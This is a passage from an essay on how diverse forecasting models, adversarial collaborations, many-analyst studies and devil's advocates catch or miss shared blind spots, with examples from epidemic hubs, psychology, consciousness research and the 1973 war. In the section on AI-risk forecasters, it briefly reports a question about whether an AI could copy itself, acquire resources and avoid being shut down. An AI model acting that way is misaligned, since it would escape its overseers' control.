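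The two 2026 studies therefore agree that a few models provide most of an ensemble's benefit. They disagree on whether organisers can do better by deliberately mixing models. Becker and colleagues' evidence on this question is weaker than it first appears.

### What the comparison of model types could miss

Two models of different types work differently but may still fail at the same time. A mechanistic model and a statistical one that both use last week's case counts will both respond late to a turn in the epidemic. Two statistical models may fail at different times if one of them also uses data from earlier years. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that other distinctions might matter more than type, such as which data a model uses, whether it represents interventions, or how its errors vary from week to week.

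There were also few single-type ensembles to compare. If a country had 12 models, four of each of three types, only 12 of the 220 possible groups of three would contain a single type, and only 3 of the 495 groups of four. Those single-type groups would also reuse the same few models, so one unusually good or bad model could determine the result. Becker and colleagues present results only where there were at least ten ensembles of each kind, and warn that the small samples limit their conclusions about model types.

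The European study included no near-duplicate models, so its result doesn't show what would happen in a hub where several teams submit almost the same forecast. Dudley and Eisenberg found many near-duplicates in the American hub, and replacing one is the change most likely to improve an ensemble.

The measure of distance has a different weakness, which is that forecasts can lie far apart simply because one of them is bad. The comparison would be better evidence about diversity if the ensembles' members had been equally accurate, but Becker and colleagues do not report matching them for accuracy. They describe their finding as contrary to Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, but that identity doesn't apply to medians or to the score they used.

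Taking the median also hides what a dissimilar model contributes. Suppose five teams forecast 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 3,000 cases. If the last team had forecast 1,200 instead, the median would still be 1,050, but the mean would fall from 1,410 to 1,050. Becker and colleagues repeated their experiment on ensemble size with means and got very similar curves, but the comparison of types they present uses medians.

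Hubs have good reasons to prefer the median. In the thesis *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, Grimbeck (2026) tested 15 models on 324 simulated epidemics and 96 alternative histories of COVID-19 in Norway. On the simulated epidemics, the median beat both the individual models and weighted combinations. A wildly wrong forecast has little effect on the median, which helps when some models occasionally fail badly. However, the median gives a less precise estimate when all the models perform well. Grimbeck also found that correlated errors limit how good any ensemble can be.

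A very inaccurate forecast sometimes improves an ensemble. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) describes forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts made on 27 November 2021. Three of the models scored 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4 for the fourth week ahead, on a scale where lower is better. The model that scored 123.4 helped the ensemble most because it alone forecast too many deaths. Nearly all the others forecast slightly too few, so including it brought the mean closer to the outcome.

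In a median, the same forecast would have counted as one more value on the high side, however high it was. That limits its effect on the published forecast, but a health agency that sees only the median would not know that one model predicted far more deaths than the rest.

### Choosing models for what they add

Kim, Ray and Reich propose measuring a model's value by removing it and seeing how much worse the ensemble becomes. A second version of their measure averages this effect over all the smaller ensembles that the model could join. For averaged forecasts scored by squared error, they show that a model is more valuable when it is accurate, when it errs in the opposite direction from the others, and when the others resemble each other.

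Some evidence supports choosing models for how well they perform together. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using past results to pick an ensemble. Picking the models with the best individual records beat a random choice of the same size 63% of the time, while picking the group that had performed best together did so 88% of the time. In a direct comparison, the second method did better at about 90% of ensemble sizes, with an average improvement of 6%.

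Becker and colleagues also tried selecting models by past performance and found no consistent advantage. Each week they chose the models with the best individual scores over the previous four weeks. Their result is evidence against choosing the most accurate models, but they didn't test whether choosing models that work well together would help. Fox and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because a group can perform well together just by containing good models.

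The UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of hospital admissions show when differences between models are useful. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the agency's influenza ensemble's error was 58% lower than the average of its individual models, while the COVID-19 ensemble was only about as accurate as the average individual model. Influenza admissions rose steeply and peaked in late December, while COVID-19 admissions hardly changed all winter. The researchers attribute the accuracy of the COVID-19 forecasts to this stability. It also left less error for an ensemble to correct.

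They then reran the models for the whole season and tested every group of three. One influenza model fitted a smooth curve and extended it, so it predicted roughly exponential growth and did worst around the peak. A random-walk model predicted little change and did well around the peak. Another model took its growth rates from previous winters. The two best groups both contained the random walk and the model based on previous winters. Each also had a third model that gave narrower ranges and did better before and after the peak.

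These models would probably all count as statistical under Becker and colleagues' labels, but they failed at different times and for different reasons. One season and five influenza models are too few to generalise from, and Kennedy and colleagues identified the best groups in hindsight. Adding a novel model can also make a group's forecasts worse. In the COVID-19 results, an experimental model that estimated the epidemic's growth rate in a new way increased the errors of the groups it joined by up to 50% around December.

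I think the evidence supports Dudley and Eisenberg's aim more than the simplest way of pursuing it, which is to recruit one model of each type. That method gives an organiser little reason to expect a better forecast. The organiser has a better chance of improving the forecast by recording when each model fails and looking for another that succeeds at those times.

### Modelling separately, discussing and modelling again

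A process missing from a model often does limited harm to a forecast for next week, because the latest counts already reflect its effects so far. Over several months, those effects can grow. Cramer and colleagues examined the two teams that forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead for every US state. The teams' errors were about three to four times as large at 20 weeks as at one week, and most of the increase came from forecasting too few deaths.

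For longer periods, modellers therefore often use scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under certain conditions, such as a given vaccination rate, without claiming that those conditions will occur.

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get such projections from several teams while protecting their independence. In mid-2020, 16 groups with 17 models projected the effects of four plans for reopening workplaces in a typical US county of 100,000 people. The plans ranged from opening everything on 15 May to keeping non-essential workplaces closed until mid-November. Each group first worked alone. An independent facilitator then led a discussion of the results, which the organisers had anonymised so that nobody would defer to a well-known team. The groups revised their models and submitted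 new projections, and the organisers averaged the resulting probability distributions, weighting each group equally.

The discussion exposed misunderstandings that would otherwise have looked like scientific disagreement. Under the plan that never reopened workplaces, every model should have reported the same number of days closed. The answers varied widely in the first round because groups had started counting from different dates, but they agreed in the second. Several models also showed that one plan could never take effect, because it allowed reopening only when new cases fell to 1% of their peak. The organisers raised the threshold to 5%.

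All the models ranked immediate reopening as the worst plan for total infections, but their estimates of how many people it would infect differed greatly. A single model's uncertainty was typically less than half that of the combined result. Shea and colleagues looked for an explanation for the models' disagreements in their structures and assumptions and found nothing obvious, which is another reason to be cautious about judging diversity from descriptions of models.

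They also compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. Those counties had a median of 48 deaths, against a projected 73, and the middle half of them fell well within the wide projected range. This supports the projection for one plan but doesn't test the ranking of all four.

If only one group has included a process in its model, the others have a good chance of learning about it, because that group can explain it before everyone models again. The procedure offers less protection when no group has thought of the process, or when the instructions exclude it. Shea and colleagues told all the groups to assume that schools stayed closed, travel restrictions continued and there was no local contact tracing. These assumptions made the results comparable, but any error in them would have affected all 17 models.

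### The Delta wave of 2021

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this work, shows what can happen when the shared instructions leave something out. For each round, its organisers usually chose two uncertain factors and set two levels for each, making four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next three to twelve months.

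In May 2021, *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) presented a set of these projections for April to September. They varied the vaccination rate and the strictness of measures such as distancing, but did not include as a factor the Delta variant, which spreads more easily than its predecessors. By late summer Delta was driving a wave that peaked at 160,000 cases a day, according to *COVID-19 hospitalizations and deaths averted under an accelerated vaccination program* (Vilches, Sah and colleagues, 2021).

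Adding more teams would have helped little because they would have worked from the same four scenarios, which had the same role as the shared specification in the software experiments.

The organisers soon added Delta. For the round that began in July 2021, nine teams assumed that it was either 40% or 60% more transmissible than the previous variant, according to *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*. Most later estimates of its transmissibility fell within the range the organisers had set. The projections gave an early warning of a resurgence but got its timing and size wrong.

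*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) suggests several causes of the error. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in more than its transmissibility, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The scenarios varied only vaccine hesitancy and Delta's transmissibility, so they covered none of these possibilities. The explanation is plausible, but Howerton and colleagues did not rerun the models with the missing changes to see how much each would reduce the error.

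Of the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022, seven became seriously unrealistic because the dominant variant changed. On average, an unanticipated variant became dominant 22 weeks into the projections. The organisers withheld another round when the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Short-term forecasts failed at the same time. When the CDC last published forecasts of case numbers, in December 2021, the reported number fell outside the ensemble's 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

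Combining the teams' forecasts helped with errors they did not share. In the weeks when the scenarios were still realistic, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the reported number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for a typical single model. The hub achieved this by averaging the teams' probabilities rather than their quantiles. If half the teams expect 1,000 cases and half expect 5,000, averaging the quantiles gives a forecast near 3,000 that no team made. Averaging the probabilities gives about even odds of a low or a high outcome, so the disagreement remains visible. From its fourth round, the hub removed the highest and lowest values before averaging, which improved its scores but could also exclude a single team that disagreed with the rest.

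The hub produced its best results over several months just after Omicron's arrival, its worst surprise. When the organisers designed the first Omicron scenarios, they already had early data from South Africa on how the variant behaved. The resulting projections followed the wave closely for three months. For cases and admissions, they outperformed the forecast hub's four-week forecasts, although those could use more recent data. People's behaviour was also fairly stable during the wave, which made the wave easier to project.

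From the next round onward, the organisers included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity. Three variants had already overturned earlier projections, so the organisers knew to allow for another. Howerton and colleagues judged that the scenarios in these later rounds stayed consistent with events throughout the evaluation period. The first of these rounds still performed poorly because the models disagreed about how immunity fades. The rounds after it correctly projected that new waves would come and roughly how large they would be, but were less accurate about when.

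## Experiments with opposed and separate research teams

The teams in the epidemic hubs used different models, but few set out to prove one another wrong. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on the tests in advance. Each side states what it expects and which results would count against it, and a neutral party often collects the data. Many-analyst studies are looser. Teams receive the same data and question, then work independently.

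### The rules of an adversarial collaboration

The psychologists Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol along with an example of its use. Its main steps are:

1. The opponents ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, settling disputes and collecting the data.
2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter writes the predictions down so that nobody can misremember them later.
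3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment.
4. They publish jointly, with separate discussions if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Mellers and her co-authors presented the method as new. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988. Latham's experiments had suggested that people work no harder towards goals they help to set than towards goals they are given, while Erez's had suggested the opposite. With Locke as mediator, Latham and Erez went through each other's procedures and, according to SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, found differences that neither could have learned from the published articles alone. For example, Latham's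 experimenters gave instructions in a friendly, supportive way, and Erez's did not. After four joint experiments, they agreed that an assigned goal works as well as one people help to set if whoever assigns it explains the reasons for it.

### A prediction that both sides got wrong

Mellers arbitrated a dispute between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman about the conjunction effect, a well-known error in judging probability. In the 1980s, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

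Some psychologists argued that the effect disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky found that it persisted when one group estimated the number of "bank tellers" and another the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused this result. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone who is either, and some participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way.

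He proposed two clearer wordings, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". Both men expected the effect to disappear with "who are". They disagreed about "and are", because Kahneman expected the effect to persist with that wording.

They ran three experiments, in which each participant judged only one of the phrases. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as "high school teachers", the participant also had to judge. These were the average estimates for 100 women like Linda:

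| Phrase | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, all three longer phrases produced a significant conjunction effect. Kahneman was right about "and are", but he and Hertwig were both wrong about "who are". The experiment revealed this shared mistake only because it included a wording for which they had made the same prediction.

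They also tested a second story, about a rebellious young man named James, which produced no conjunction effect. This made the researchers suspect the extra category, which for James was "unemployed". Hertwig proposed an experiment without extra categories, and the effect disappeared for both of his wordings. Kahneman then proposed one with five extra categories, which participants had to rank before estimating, and the effect returned. Both men had used an extra category in their earlier studies of Linda, but none of the three researchers had anticipated that it would determine whether "and are" produced the effect.

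The collaboration uncovered something both sides had overlooked. Disagreement helped by giving each man a reason to look for a flaw in a result he disliked, and the protocol gave him an experiment to test it. But the first clue came from an unexpected result about James, which neither side's theory had led them to look for.

Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation refuted wherever there were extra categories, and suggested that people think more carefully when they judge a single item. Hertwig pointed out that the average for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3 between the last two experiments, while the average for "and are" barely changed. A different choice of extra categories might therefore remove the effect. The two experiments also used students from different universities, which may account for some of the change. FORRT's *Do Frequency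 Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists a 2021 replication that found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that people misread "and".

### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this process.

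Supporters of both theories helped design the study. Before seeing the results, they agreed on the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral laboratories then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for rare targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

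| Test | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | Predicted mainly at the back, with the front adding nothing. Supported. | Predicted in the prefrontal cortex too. Supported for the kind of image, but not for its identity and hardly at all for its orientation. |
| Activity while the image is visible | Predicted to last as long as the image. Supported for the kind of image, but not for its orientation. | Predicted as a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. Only the first burst occurred. |
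| Coordination between areas | Predicted as lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex. Not found. | Predicted as brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. Not found with the agreed measure, but found in an exploratory analysis. |

The missing second burst is strong evidence against the workspace prediction. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pattern, although the same method detected it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The evidence against lasting synchrony is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that prediction was about.

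Supporters of integrated information theory answered that the results confirm their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex or global broadcasting. They accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony. Workspace supporters have published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of both theories have since worked on further tests in animals, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests.

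Both sides could keep their theories because the study tested where in the brain consciousness arises, not the mathematical or computational core of either theory, and a supporter can change the location while keeping the core. Other collaborations face this difficulty too. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on one of them, explains that researchers may end up testing peripheral claims because they need a test on which every theory makes a prediction. In the 2025 study, integrated information theory's first prediction was peripheral in this sense, since the agreed criteria did not treat it as critical.

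The two theories are also a small sample. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* cites a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200. All the agreed predictions concerned the cortex. If deeper parts of the brain contribute something that both theories leave out, each theory could have passed every test without anyone noticing the omission.

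### Why 22 forecasters barely changed their minds

People who disagree about the distant future cannot settle it with an experiment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, debated threats to humanity for four months. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

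The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

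Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence of the medians had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

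Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of movement. The first was that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because participants had spent many hours on the project and could summarise the opposing view well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was less convinced, because the skeptics had omitted the first item on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

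Different expectations for the years before 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics more, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

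Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a person's forecasts are consistent, their current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% and a skeptic at 1% both give some event a 20% chance. If it happens, they would move to 41% and 3%, a gap of 38 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 21% and 0.5%, a gap of 20.5 points. The weighted average of these gaps is 24 points, the same as the original gap. As long as the concerned participant's forecast stays higher, a question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about how likely the event is. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had often agreed about AI's near future.

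The groups also differed in which questions were most informative to them. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while for the skeptics they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Questions about economic effects and most AI capabilities mattered less than public debate might suggest. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds.

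Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for the remaining explanations, differences in long-term expectations and in worldviews. The skeptics' forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

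The study can't separate these worldviews from the participants' occupations, because nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may understate how much a debate would move people with less settled views.

The way participants chose their questions is more relevant to shared omissions than their failure to agree. Both groups put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. If both are wrong, the search for cruxes was unlikely to reveal the error, because it favoured questions that participants expected to change their minds or narrow the gap between the groups. Krogh and Vedelsby's neural networks had the same limitation when they were trained only on the examples where their outputs differed most.

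Opposed groups can also be wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A compromise between the two forecasts would have been less accurate than the specialists' alone. Most of the questions in the 2023 study don't resolve until 2030.

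### How often opponents change their minds

The AI forecasters' reluctance to change their minds was not unusual. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had admitted thorough defeat.

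When opposed researchers don't completely change their minds after collaborating, one explanation is that people defend their own theories. Another is that both sides are often partly right. An arbiter of several collaborations thought that the results had not yet justified a complete change of mind, and that both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand.

Most participants nevertheless rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. The sample is favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory is wrong may also avoid collaborating. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main advocates refuse.

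The participants' most useful observation for catching omissions is that having to justify every design choice made them notice some that another team might consider arbitrary. Arbiters could see that each side, working alone, would have made different choices and reached a confident result that contradicted the other's. Opponents can therefore improve a study even when neither persuades the other, but they have no reason to challenge a choice that both would have made.

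### Separate teams with the same data

Many-analyst studies show how much researchers' choices differ even when nobody asks them to disagree. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues reported on 29 teams that had analysed the same football records to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players, and nine did not.

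Two larger studies found similar disagreement. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and her colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to gamble, and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant result. In 2022, Nate Breznau and his colleagues reported on 73 teams that used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

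Breznau and his colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in results. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained hardly any of it either. Choosing teams for their opposing opinions may therefore add little more variety to the analysis than choosing them at random. Opposing opinions are more likely to help while researchers are still deciding what to measure.

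This variety is useful because it shows how much a published result depends on one team's choices, which a single analysis would hide. It protects less well against gaps in the data. The football records listed how many cards each referee gave each player but not what the players did to earn them, so no team could check whether players with lighter and darker skin had committed the same fouls. Adding more teams would not have changed that.

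A prediction contest shows the effect of shared data more directly. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported on 160 teams that used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. Even the best predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of a simple model with four variables. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, some families were hard for every team to predict. The data may have lacked whatever made those families different, or the families' outcomes may have depended on chance.

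Teams can also share wrong expectations about their own work. Botvinik-Nezer and her colleagues set up markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would find each result. The bettors, including those who had analysed the data themselves, overestimated the number of significant findings.

### Testing what both sides accept

An organiser can avoid the limits of a shared dataset by having each team collect its own data. Isch and colleagues cite research in which teams designed their own experiments on the same question and found effects in opposite directions. Such a study costs more, and its results are harder to interpret because the teams may measure different things. But at least one team may record something that is missing from the others' data.

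Opponents can also test some of the claims they agree on, as Hertwig and Kahneman did with the wording "who are". The AI forecasters could have spent some of their time asking what evidence would overturn the shared forecasts they were most confident in.

This works only for assumptions that somebody can state. Hertwig and Kahneman could not have listed the effect of the extra category as a common assumption until James's story gave them a reason to think about it. An arbiter from the opponents' own field is badly placed to find assumptions that neither side can state, and the protocol encourages that choice by asking for a trusted colleague. An organiser can add a person from outside the field, or appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever both opponents accept.

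## Red teams and devil's advocates assigned to attack core assumptions

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a position, whatever he or she believes. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the 1580s to collect every argument against a candidate for sainthood. A red team is a group that does similar work, attacking a plan, a system or the assumptions behind it. An organiser can assign either one to challenge a belief that everyone in the field accepts.

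### Breaking the system or doubting its premises

A red team working within the stated assumptions of Knight and Leveson's radar program would look for echoes that make the program violate its specification, while one attacking those assumptions would ask whether the 15 launch conditions cover every threat.

A red team that looks for faults in a program can prove it has found one by comparing the program's output with the specification. A team that questions the specification itself has to persuade people with an argument about the outside world, which makes its work harder to commission and to score. However, only this second kind of team has much chance of finding a shared omission.

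US intelligence agencies have written procedures for challenging core assumptions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) defines three complementary ones. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down and question the assumptions behind their reading of the evidence. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, they list all the possible explanations, compare each with the same evidence and concentrate on evidence that counts against it. With indicators, they choose observable events in advance and review them periodically for signs of change.

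The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 shows what each step would involve. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reprints what American agencies were writing that week. In its bulletin of 6 October, the CIA judged that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. It described exercises in Egypt, where the air force and navy seemed to be training normally. Three days earlier, the CIA had reported a Syrian officer's explanation that his country was moving units to the front because it feared an Israeli attack.

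Analysts running a key assumptions check would have asked what these judgments depended on. One assumption was that Arab leaders would not start a war they expected to lose. The bulletin called a military adventure "suicidal" for Syria's president. Israeli military intelligence similarly believed that Egypt would wait to attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

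A rival account can explain the same facts. In it, the exercises hide the movement of an attacking army, the Syrian units are at the front to advance, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wants a limited war to force negotiations, even if he can't win it.

The last step is to find observations that the two accounts predict differently. In an invented example, an analyst gives war a 10% chance and thinks a military build-up is 90% likely if war is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. Seeing the build-up raises the analyst's estimate only to 11%. If the analyst thinks an evacuation of Soviet advisers' families is 50% likely before a war and 2% likely otherwise, seeing the evacuation alone would raise the estimate from 10% to about 74%. The Soviet Union did begin flying families out of Egypt and Syria shortly before the attack.

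All of this is easier in hindsight. Analysts, like the opponents in an adversarial collaboration, can't list an explanation that nobody has thought of. The method works best on assumptions that people hold without noticing but recognise once somebody writes them down.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in the laboratory

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups analyse a business case in one of three ways. In devil's advocacy, half the group drafted a plan, and the other half criticised its assumptions and recommendations without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the other half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated. Consensus groups talked until everyone could accept a plan.

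Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attributed the conflict groups' advantage to better use of individual members' abilities.

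Later experiments disagreed about which technique is better. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the design with a computerised business game, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested most in factories and research. Members of both kinds of conflict group were more satisfied than members of the consensus groups, the reverse of the 1986 result. But only two groups of managers used each method, and high investment suggests long-term planning but doesn't prove that a decision was good. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two techniques in 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, although the groups took longer to finish their plans.

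Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, many of which compared these techniques with an expert's recommendation that nobody criticised. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert alone, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

These experiments compared assigned conflict with little or no conflict. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned conflict with sincere dissent, and she describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The researchers had secretly scripted every message the participants received. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, one member appeared to argue for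 a much larger sum, using the same arguments whether from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

The second experiment, which Nemeth and her co-authors published in 2001, used a management problem and eight rounds of discussion. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to hold it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to propose more or better solutions, even though the third devil's advocate held the same belief and used the same words.

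Because the arguments were scripted, the experiments isolate how listeners react to knowing that someone assigned the criticism. They can't show whether a devil's advocate would find a flaw that others had missed, which matters more for omissions. The second experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, not whether a real decision turned out well.

Experiments with real discussions also favour sincere disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Half the groups used a devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

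Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate.

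A dissenter can improve a group's decision without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed succeeded more often, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. However, the members of each group already had the necessary facts between them, while in a shared omission nobody may have the missing facts.

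These results help explain why reviews of devil's advocacy reach different conclusions. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation based partly on a systematic review, found moderate to strong evidence that it works. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it did not lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident. Having a devil's advocate is often better than having no critic, but usually worse than having a critic who sincerely disagrees.

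Organisers who want sincere dissent have to find people who will provide it. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures a person's tendency to take the role, developed using four studies with 1,481 participants in total. The questionnaire could help with recruitment, but nobody has shown that high scorers find more omissions.

### Two responses to the surprise of 1973

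After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission of inquiry led by the judge Shimon Agranat recommended more competition among intelligence assessments. The military intelligence directorate also set up a small review unit, often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, which roughly means "the opposite is likely".

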